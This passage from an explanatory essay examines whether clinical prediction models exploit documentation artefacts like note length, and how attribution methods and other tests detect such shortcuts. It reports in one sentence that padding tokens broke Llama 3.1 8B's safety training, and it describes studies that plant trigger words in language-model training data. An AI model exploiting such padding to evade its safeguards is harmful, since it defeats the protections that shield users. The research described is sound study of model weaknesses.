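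In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the score improved care. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" of nurses.

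The trial covered 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals from two health systems in the north-eastern United States. A computer randomly assigned 37 units to show the score and 37 to continue with usual care. Nurses and doctors in the first group saw a green, yellow or red icon for each patient, updated every hour, for a year at each site. The analysis included 60,893 hospital stays.

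| Outcome | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | 0.986 (0.929–1.047) |
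| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.914 (0.902–0.926) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower where staff saw the score. NEJM Journal Watch gives the absolute risks as 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Rossetti and colleagues report that stays were 11.2% shorter, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to 8.6%. The risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. The researchers interpret this as teams recognising trouble sooner, which fits the fall in deaths, but it also means more use of expensive beds.

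The effect on mortality may be smaller than it appears. The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so someone who moved to intensive care and died there would count only as a transfer. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 extra transfers and about 100 fewer deaths. The extra transfers could account for part of the difference in deaths, but probably not all of it, since that would require nearly all of those patients to have died. The trial also left out patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any such event. If the score prompted some of those orders, the deaths that followed would be missing from the intervention group's count.

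Even with these reservations, a randomised trial is much stronger evidence than an AUROC, because outcomes can improve only if the score changes what people do. But the trial tested a complete system of selected inputs, an hourly score and a display that the whole team could see, so we cannot separate the contribution of the counts from that of the topics in the notes. The trial is also not evidence for a network that has learned by itself to associate short notes with survival.

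### Copied text and changing habits

Much of the text in a modern record is copied or imported. *Identification of Semantically Similar Sentences in Clinical Notes* cites an analysis of 23,630 notes in which staff had typed 18% of the text in a typical note, copied 46% and imported 36%. The paper uses the term "note bloat" for the redundant and sometimes wrong text that templates and copying introduce.

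In a 1,000-word note with these proportions, a worried clinician who typed twice as much as usual would add 180 words. Copying in all of yesterday's note could add 1,000. The effect of worry on length is then small compared with the variation from copying. The proportions may differ for nursing notes, and some of the extra text is informative, since imported laboratory results show that someone ordered tests. But when staff copy each note into the next and add to it, length increasingly measures how many days the patient has been in hospital.

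Record systems differ even more than individual habits. In the databases Rossetti and colleagues used, one medical centre had 698 million data points for 123,981 patients, or about 5,600 per patient, and another had 192 million for 188,512, or about 1,000 per patient. They attribute the difference to the centres' different software. A model that predicted severity from the number of entries alone would score the first centre's patients as far sicker.

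A hospital can also change note length suddenly, for example by introducing a template that adds 100 words to every note. In the earlier example of a network with 500 positions, each filler token lowered the log-odds of death by 0.005. When a 200-word note grows to 300 words, it loses 100 filler tokens, so the log-odds rise by 0.5. A predicted risk of 10% becomes about 15%, although the patient's condition hasn't changed.

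If every note gained the same 100 words and none reached the limit, the network would still rank the patients in the same order. The AUROC would stay the same, but more patients would cross any fixed alarm threshold. In practice the ranking would change too, because notes already over 500 words would not lose any padding. Longer notes could also push real observations out of the part the network reads.

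AI scribes, which draft notes from recordings of conversations between clinicians and patients, could cause a shift of this kind on a large scale. A network that relies on padding will predict higher risks if the drafts are longer than the notes they replace, and lower risks if they are shorter. Predictions that are too low are more dangerous because staff may miss patients who need help. While only some staff use the software, two patients in the same condition could also get different predictions.

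### Repeating what clinicians already suspect

A documentation pattern can signal real illness but be of little use if it appears only after staff have recognised the problem. A well-studied example is the first version of the Epic sepsis model, which Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, developed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection.

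Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues treated the first of these orders as the moment of suspicion and measured the model's performance using only its predictions up to that moment. For comparison, they trained a simple model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

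| Predictions included | AUROC, Epic model | AUROC, simple model |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The Epic model did no better than guessing before clinicians had begun to act. Part of the decline occurred because sepsis is harder to predict earlier. The typical record of a patient with sepsis held 22 orders at the time of the first suspicious order, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. The simple model's performance also fell, by 0.09, although it could not use orders. The Epic model's performance fell by 0.15, and Kamran and colleagues suggest that the larger drop reflects inputs that incorporated clinicians' intuition.

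Epic has since replaced the model, and the new version does much better on this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspicion. Developers can therefore build a sepsis model that does more than repeat what clinicians suspect. But the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it excluded patients whose sepsis went untreated, for whom an independent warning would be most valuable.

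The result also depends on which order counts as the first sign of suspicion. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), requiring predictions to precede orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC under two of three definitions. Under one of those two, the AUROC dropped to 0.75 when predictions had to precede the first lactate test. Lactate was the most common first order in the Michigan study, so an evaluation that ignores lactate orders can make a model seem to predict sepsis early when a doctor was already investigating.

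Most of these figures use only the highest score from each stay, which makes the model look better. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the new Epic model's AUROC was 0.86 by stay but 0.62 when they assessed every prediction separately. The second figure is closer to what a doctor experiences when looking at a single score.

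CONCERN is designed to reflect clinicians' suspicion. How much a clinician learns from such a model depends on what they already know. Doctors learn nothing from a model that detects the antibiotics they have just ordered, but they may learn a great deal from a score that combines a nurse's scattered comments they have not read. The nurse who wrote those comments learns less, although the score may help her persuade a colleague to come.

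### Five criteria

A documentation pattern is easier to defend as a clinical signal if it has a stated mechanism, is available at prediction time, is stable across sites and years, persists when documentation habits change, and adds to what staff already know.

| Criterion | Padding | Note length | CONCERN's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | Only as a stand-in for length | Plausible, but mixed with other causes | Yes, defined before the trial |
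| Available in time | Yes, if the notes are | Only for notes finished by then | Yes, with hourly updates |
| Stable across sites and years | No, it changes with the length limit | Doubtful, because software and templates differ | Some evidence, from two health systems |
| Withstands changed habits | No | No | Partly |
| Adds to what staff know | Not shown | Not shown | Probably, for doctors |

Researchers usually work with completed records, so they can easily overlook whether a note was available at the time of prediction. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* reports that staff finalised about 5% of clearly identified admission notes in MIMIC-III, the database behind *ISeeU2*, only after the event a model was supposed to predict. The length of such a note may partly reflect the outcome. The proportion may differ for the nursing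 notes that *ISeeU2* used, but their completion times need checking too.

The CONCERN trial provides some evidence of stability. Its model was trained at one health system on records from 2015 to 2019, validated at the other, and then used in both between 2020 and 2022, while the pandemic was disrupting nursing. Local checks are still needed even when a model does well at several sites. Wong and colleagues found that, even after each of the four health systems had tuned the new Epic model to its own patients, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37.

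CONCERN is most vulnerable on the criterion of habits. Its inputs are informative because nurses choose to do more than the rules require. If a hospital made hourly checks compulsory, an extra reading would no longer indicate concern, and someone would have to redefine what counts as unusual. Nurses who know how the score works might also record more to raise it. A hospital can at least monitor whether a named input becomes less informative, but a change in the amount of padding may go unnoticed because nobody meant it to be an input.

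Predictions can also change how much staff write. If staff check patients with low predicted risks less often, they will write less about them, and a model that relies on note length will lower those risks further. Lipton and colleagues recall a related case from 2015, where a model predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, and a hospital that relied on the prediction might have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive.

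To test the last criterion, a developer could ask nurses to rate their concern about each patient and check whether note length still improves the forecast once that rating is known. If it does not, the hospital could use the rating instead, which has a clear meaning and does not change when someone edits a template. However, collecting ratings would add to nurses' work, which CONCERN's developers wanted to avoid by using entries nurses already make.

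## Can attributions reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez write that Shapley values were "instrumental to discover" how their network treated padding. But they already suspected that note length played a part, and the padding scores fitted their "original conjecture". A hospital is usually in a harder position because it has a model that predicts well but doesn't know which artefact, if any, the model has learned.

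Researchers can study this problem by planting an artefact in the training data, confirming that the model uses it, and checking whether the attributions reveal it.

### Words planted in the training data

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words in three sets of texts: short extracts from film reviews, whole film reviews of roughly 200 tokens, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The simplest shortcut was a single new word that always appeared with one label. In a harder version, the word indicated the label only if another special word was also in the text. In the hardest, two words appeared together and their order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues copied texts from the original data, inserted the words at random positions and set the labels to match. Adding these copies made each dataset 20% larger.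 They then trained BERT and an LSTM on the enlarged datasets.

To confirm that the models used the planted words, the researchers tested them on new texts that all contained the shortcut. The models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. On ordinary texts, the planted shortcuts lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who checked accuracy only on those texts would not have noticed the problem.

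Bastings and colleagues then ranked the tokens of each text by attribution and measured precision, the share of the top places that went to planted words. For a single planted word, this is how often the method ranked it first. They tested the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the embedding, integrated gradients and LIME. LIME hides random words and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, as KernelSHAP does, but with different weights. These are the precisions for whole film reviews:

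| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

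(The LSTM has no mask token, so its mask-token row uses the token for unknown words.)

No method was best for both networks. Ranking words by the size of the gradient identified nearly every planted word in BERT. In the LSTM, it identified only about half the words in ordered pairs, and in toxic comments it ranked a single planted word first only 37% of the time. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding worked well for the LSTM but badly for BERT. LIME did reasonably well on both, but it needed at least 1,000 altered copies of each text.

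The choice of baseline made a large difference for BERT. Integrated gradients ranked the single-word shortcut first in 99% of film reviews with the mask token as the baseline and in 28% with padding. The mask token did better in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The scale of the explained output also mattered. For single words in toxic comments, precision with the mask token was 0.69 when the attributions explained log-odds and about 0.28 when they explained probabilities.

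Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, but their results are indirect evidence about it because KernelSHAP resembles LIME and GradientSHAP is built on integrated gradients. The results were so sensitive to small choices that nobody can assume SHAP would have found the planted words.

A shortcut can also be rare. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in about 0.3% of the film reviews used to train GPT-2, an early language model. When the sentiment linked to a planted name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points. A name in so few texts would have little effect on a global ranking that averages attributions over all of them. LIME and a new method that traces the network's attention both distinguished the planted name from a random one better than integrated gradients did. But the researchers compared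 scores at positions where they knew a name appeared, and they did not test SHAP.

### Why length is harder to highlight

Bastings and colleagues planted words because each attribution belongs to one token, so a highlight can point to a word but not to a property of the whole text. They doubt that a reader could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words.

Length is a property of this kind. In the earlier example of a network that counts padding, the filler tokens in a short note can together outweigh any single word. But each changes the log-odds by only 0.005, so a list of the ten most important tokens would probably contain no padding. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez saw the effect because they pooled the scores of all the filler tokens, which requires first thinking of them as a group. If a network with a working padding mask picks up length from the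 words themselves, there are no filler scores to pool.

Networks readily learn properties that no single word contains. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite short comments in a formal or casual style, so that style correlated with the emotion BERT was learning to recognise. BERT was right on 89% of test comments with the same correlation and 30% when the researchers reversed it. An attribution chart for this model could highlight some formal words, but the reader would have to work out that the words were all formal.

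### Artefacts the user has not been told about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the hospital's problem more directly, using images, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the picture.

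The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they added an artefact (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class of images. They then added the artefact to images that a network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as reliant on the artefact if more than 85% of these images moved to the artefact's class. They counted a network as sound if no artefact moved 10% or more of the images to any class.

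Next they compared attribution maps, which colour each pixel by its importance. Their similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. As a rough guide, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for integrated gradients when the artefact was a tag:

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
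| Reliant network on a tagged image, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Sound network on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Reliant and sound networks on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reliant and sound networks on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.39 |

If the engineer happens to look at a tagged image, the map will highlight the tag, but it will do much the same for a network that ignores the tag. On the dog photographs, the maps for networks that ignored the tag matched the ideal "tag only" map almost as well as the maps for networks that relied on it. Such false alarms mean that a highlighted artefact doesn't prove the network relies on it.

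None of the attribution methods revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Of the three artefacts, it is the most like note length, because it has no distinct shape that would show up on a map.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a tag when the user sees only untagged images. But the values in the last row of the table, 0.35 and 0.39, are weak similarity by their own guide, so the maps for the two kinds of network did differ. The engineer can't use this difference because she has one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

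They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not suitable for use) to 5 (definitely suitable). Among people who had not been told about possible artefacts, the median rating for a network that relied on them was 4 without an explanation and 3 with attribution maps. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. The median was also 3 among people who saw the maps and had been told about the artefacts. The only group to reject the network, with a median of 2, knew about the artefacts and used a different type of tool that measures dependence on concepts the user names.

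Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps might contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human viewer with a second network. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the second network on integrated-gradients maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell which kind had produced each map from the rest. It was right 72 to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and 99 to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images that had no artefact and belonged to unrelated classes, although a person would see nothing unusual in those maps.

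The three studies are compatible because they measure different things. Bastings and colleagues tested whether a known artefact ranks first. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a map helps a person find an unknown one, and Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the map contains any trace of it. A map can contain a trace that no person can detect. The second network could detect it only after training on maps from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted into reliant and sound, and a hospital would need to know its artefact already to build such a collection.

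### Tests of Shapley methods

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) included GradientSHAP in a test of false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, which made it a clue. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it gave no clue. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version reached an AUROC of 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which confirms that they relied on the watermark.

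GradientSHAP did not reflect this difference. When a test photograph had a watermark, the average pixel there received about twice the importance of the average pixel in the whole image, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues also compared networks for which the watermark was a clue with those for which it was useless. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 68% of the variation in its importance, while whether the network had learned to use it explained 2%.

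They then recoded the images so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were just as accurate, but GradientSHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than usual. The scores therefore depended on the size of the input numbers.

This weakens the padding result in *ISeeU2*, but does not overturn it. Clark and colleagues studied images, used default settings and ignored the signs of the scores, whereas the scores of most padding tokens in *ISeeU2* pointed towards survival. Still, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez had no comparison network trained on notes whose length was unrelated to death, so nobody can tell how much of the padding's score would have appeared anyway.

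Results for text are more encouraging, but they come from easier tests. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, the emergency vignettes also contained alarming words that should not have affected the decision. These made up 12 to 19% of the highest-scoring words, compared with about 25% for a random ranking, so KernelSHAP and the other methods did not wrongly indicate that the model relied on them. However, the audit included only vignettes that the model had classified correctly, which excludes cases where an alarming word caused an error.

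*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) used a "pointing game", in which the researchers know where the highest scores should fall because of how they built each text. SHAP did well and LIME did worst. Bastings and colleagues had found LIME to be one of the more dependable methods, so a method's good result on one task doesn't reliably predict how it will do on another.

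Two studies applied SHAP to models whose weaknesses nobody had planted. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) examined a network that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. PartitionSHAP highlighted artefacts of the transcription alongside words about the picture, a useful lead that was available because the artefacts were tokens. But for the 20 tokens that integrated gradients ranked as most important, the two methods agreed on the direction of effect for only 11, little better than chance. A developer would learn that the transcription needed checking, but could not reliably tell which way it pushed the predictions.

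*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) started from a model's mistakes in detecting phishing and spam. In one misclassified message, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the model strongly towards the label "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The study infers that the model had learned to treat a professional style as a sign of legitimacy. Starting from errors is sensible because it requires no theory about their cause. But a person still had to interpret those few words as evidence of style, and the attributions alone could not confirm that interpretation.

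### Stopwords in discharge summaries

Real clinical notes are messier than any of these texts. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) used 467 hospital discharge summaries for patients with kidney stones. They trained ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to predict whether a patient's stay had been longer than the median. They discuss both LIME and SHAP but used only LIME in their experiments.

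The researchers collected the top ten tokens from each of 20 summaries. The most frequent included "no", "and", "Your" and underscores. When they filtered out stopwords and symbols, the list looked much more medical, with "pain", "blood", "ureteral" (concerning the tube from kidney to bladder) and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera). They also deleted the top tokens one at a time. The first one or two deletions usually reduced the model's confidence sharply, but after three or four, further deletions changed little, so most of the words in a top-ten list barely affected the model's confidence.

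Miok and colleagues treat the stopwords as a weakness of the explanation, but the model could also be relying on them. "Your" probably comes from the instructions addressed to the patient, and the database uses underscores where it has removed names and dates. Both could reveal which template the hospital used or how much staff wrote, and a network could learn from either. Since nobody planted a shortcut, the study cannot show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. But if a developer filters out such tokens to make the chart look sensible, the chart can no longer reveal a shortcut that depends on them.

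In another experiment, Miok and colleagues wrote an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and created 500 versions with random words missing. Many were barely readable, but the model still gave 86 of the 500 (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 of a long stay. LIME and SHAP's sampling methods both use such predictions as evidence about the original note.

The 17.2% is hard to interpret because Miok and colleagues do not report the prediction for the intact note, so readers can't tell how much the damage changed it. One damaged version that scored 0.778 still contained "65-year-old", "diabetes", "chronic disease", "pain" and "nitroglycerin", and a doctor might also predict a long stay from those words. The model was also trained on kidney stone cases, so a note about chest pain was unlike its training data even before anyone removed words.

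### A success, and a search without attributions

Attributions have exposed a serious shortcut in medical models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021). Their attribution maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

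Two circumstances helped expose the shortcut. First, the networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, so there was already reason to suspect some shortcut, though not this one. Because attributions readily highlight conspicuous marks, this worse performance was also important evidence that the problem was real. Second, anyone who knows where the lungs are can see that a letter at the edge of the film is the wrong place to look for pneumonia. In a nursing note, a word's position doesn't show in the same way whether it is relevant.

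Another approach is to search for shortcuts without attributions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, gave a language model training texts without their labels and asked it to propose superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. They kept the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then had a language model edit each pattern out of some texts while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed.

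The last step matters because a model may not use every pattern in the data. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, while RoBERTa, a similar network trained on the same data, relied on only six. On a sentiment task, the method found no patterns that the model used.

This search replaces one person's suspicion with a long list of automatically generated ones. "Fewer than 200 words" is easy to write as a true-or-false program, so the search could in principle include note length. But it finds only patterns that the language model generates, and lengthening a note without changing its meaning is harder than deleting a word.

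### Limits that no estimator can remove

The problems so far might seem to call for better estimates or more careful experiments. Some criticisms apply even to exact Shapley values.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game behind Shapley values does not suit the purposes people use it for. Its mathematical properties can conflict with what people expect of an explanation, and the paper recommends it only in narrow settings where the values have a clear meaning. In the earlier example, body mass index received a high attribution in a model that did not use it. Chen and colleagues' discussion of that case suggests a partial solution, which is to choose how to remove inputs according to the question. That works for a careful analyst, but readers cannot tell from most charts which method the analyst chose.

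Huang and Marques-Silva object more specifically that Shapley values can misrepresent which inputs are relevant to a prediction. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other inputs take, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables.

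For example, an invented alarm sounds if a note contains "pain", unless the note also contains all three of "afebrile" (without fever), "alert" and "stable". One patient's note contains all four words, so the alarm is silent. The three reassuring words guarantee silence whether or not the note contains "pain", and no smaller set of words does, so "pain" is irrelevant.

Now suppose that an unknown word is equally likely to be present or absent. When the words become known in random order, "pain" is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the reassuring words. It raises the probability of an alarm by 7/16, 6/16, 4/16 or 0 respectively. Its Shapley value is the average:

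$$\phi_{\text{pain}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{7}{16} + \frac{6}{16} + \frac{4}{16} + 0\right) = \frac{17}{64} \approx 0.27$$

The probability of an alarm falls from 7/16 to 0 once all four words are known, so the scores of the other three words must sum to −45/64, or about −0.23 each. The irrelevant word has the largest score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reaches the same result with a decision tree that has one irrelevant input and three relevant ones.

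A defender of Shapley values could reply that "pain" has a positive value, which correctly indicates that it pushes towards an alarm. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this defence because, in its example, the irrelevant input plays no part either in producing the prediction or in changing it. The two sides are answering different questions. A chart with "pain" at the top would mislead a clinician who asks why the alarm stayed silent for this patient, but a developer who wants to know which words the alarm responds to in general would be right to list "pain". Someone looking for a shortcut is asking something closer to the developer's question, so the paper's objection matters less in that case.

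*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, including whether it uses a spurious feature. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity is close to additivity. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

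Two hypothetical models use only note length to predict death, and both assign a 400-word note log-odds of death that are 2 higher than for an empty note. Completeness therefore requires an attribution of +2 for length in both. Predicted risk rises steadily with length in the first model, but peaks at 300 words and then falls in the second. Adding 50 words to the note would raise the predicted risk in the first model and lower it in the second, even though their attributions are the same.

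The theorem shows only that these methods can fail, and integrated gradients did find many of the words that Bastings and colleagues planted. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. For the two models above, one extra run with 50 more words would be enough.

An input can also receive a large attribution when it is neither connected with the outcome nor a shortcut. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such an input a suppressor. Suppose that sicker patients have longer notes, but half the wards use a template that adds 100 words to every note. A good model would subtract 100 words from the length of any note with the template's heading. The heading would then receive an attribution towards survival, although patients on those wards are no healthier than others. A developer who mistook the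 heading for a shortcut and removed it would make the predictions worse.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that, for Shapley values, the effect may depend on how the game defines absent inputs. *cc-Shapley* (2026) proposes a version that accounts for the causes of each input, which requires knowing those causes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) instead adjusts the weights of a simple model fitted by LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method. This correction reduced false positives on a benchmark built for this purpose.

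Closely related inputs cause another difficulty. The number of words in a patient's notes and the number of entries nurses make may carry almost the same information, so one training run can produce a network that relies mainly on words, and another run an equally accurate network that relies mainly on entries. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning it orders every pair of inputs. A ranking that follows each network will reverse when the hospital retrains the network, while one that stays the same will be wrong about at least one of them. The remaining option is to leave words and entries tied. A developer then learns that the model may depend on how much nurses record, but not which measure it uses.

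## How can reliance on note length be tested and removed?

A developer who suspects that a model depends on how much nurses write can test this without attributions. The simplest test requires only word counts and outcomes, while the most demanding requires data from a second hospital. Each test misses something, so passing one is weak evidence that a model does not depend on note length.

### Predict from length alone

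The first step is to fit a model whose only input is the number of words written about each patient. Its AUROC shows how much length could help any network trained on the same data. The model should allow for a curved relationship between length and risk, because risk could be high for both very short and very long notes.

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez did not fit such a model, but their published quartiles allow a rough calculation. The result is an estimate made here, not a figure from their paper. It assumes that note lengths are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The quartiles of a bell curve are 1.349 standard deviations apart, which gives the spread of each group:

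| Natural logarithm of word count | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile (711 and 890 words) | 6.567 | 6.791 |
| Median (934 and 1,135 words) | 6.839 | 7.034 |
| Third quartile (1,286 and 1,492 words) | 7.159 | 7.308 |
| Distance between quartiles | 0.593 | 0.517 |
| Standard deviation (distance ÷ 1.349) | 0.439 | 0.383 |

The AUROC is the chance that a random patient who died has longer notes than a random survivor. The difference between their two logarithms also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 7.034 − 6.839 = 0.195 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.439^2 + 0.383^2} = 0.583$. The chance that this difference is positive is

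$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.195}{0.583}\right) = \Phi(0.334) \approx 0.63$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

The 500-word cap left the network less information about note length. If the published lengths exclude stopwords, the same assumptions imply that about 8% of survivors and 2% of patients who died had notes shorter than the cap, and the capped length alone has an AUROC of about 0.53. If the lengths include stopwords, and these made up 30% of the text, the AUROC is about 0.58. The network reached 0.863, so it must have used much more than the amount of padding.

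The p-value in the paper doesn't indicate this size. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez report p = 0.000 for the difference in length, which means the value rounds to zero. The Mann–Whitney test they used tests whether the AUROC of length differs from 0.5. With 1,659 deaths and 15,311 survivors, that AUROC would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.0075. An AUROC of 0.525 would therefore give a p-value below 0.001, although a predictor that weak is almost useless.

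A high AUROC for length shows that the data contain a signal, not that the network uses it.

### Keep the words and change the padding

The next test runs the trained network on the same notes with different amounts of padding. If the mask works, the predictions should stay the same apart from tiny rounding differences. Any larger change shows that padding affects the output.

A network with exactly 500 positions needs a variation on this, because the number of words determines the number of filler tokens. The developer can replace some of the filler with another token, such as the one for unknown words. In the earlier example, where each filler token lowers the log-odds by 0.005, replacing 100 of them with a token that has no effect would raise the log-odds by 0.5. Real replacement tokens may have effects of their own, so several are worth trying.

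The test should measure the output that matters to users. Himelstein and colleagues found that unmasked filler tokens changed the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B relatively little, yet caused its safety training to fail. The model refused most harmful requests when there were fewer than 32 filler tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them when there were 128.

A model can pass this test and still infer a note's length from its words. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, used a method that could reveal this. They rechecked an earlier finding by Liu that conservative Reddit users' comments seemed to have become more alike after late 2022, compared with those of liberal users. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month. This kept the lengths but not the topics, authors or dates,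 and still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

A hospital could do the same by replacing each patient's notes with another patient's notes of equal length, chosen regardless of outcome, and recalculating the AUROC. If the network ignores length, the AUROC should fall to about 0.5. Any excess over 0.5 comes from length and from content that tends to go with it. To separate length from content, Liu and Shu also built artificial groups by cutting comments from a single pool to the observed lengths, so that only length differed. This reproduced 78% of the difference, so most of the effect came from length itself.

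### Compare patients with equally long notes

Length cannot help a network rank two patients whose notes are equally long. The developer can therefore divide the patients into bands by word count and compare the AUROC within each band with the overall AUROC. When Liu and Shu compared comments within five length bands, the difference between the two groups shrank from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant.

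A lower AUROC within bands is harder to interpret in patient data. If sicker patients have longer notes, patients in the same band are more alike in how ill they are, and so harder to rank even for a model that ignores length. The bands that matter most may also contain few deaths. Under the log-normal estimate, and if the published lengths exclude stopwords, only about 27 of the patients who died in the *ISeeU2* data had notes with any padding. An AUROC of 0.85 for the padded notes would then have a margin of error of about ±0.09.

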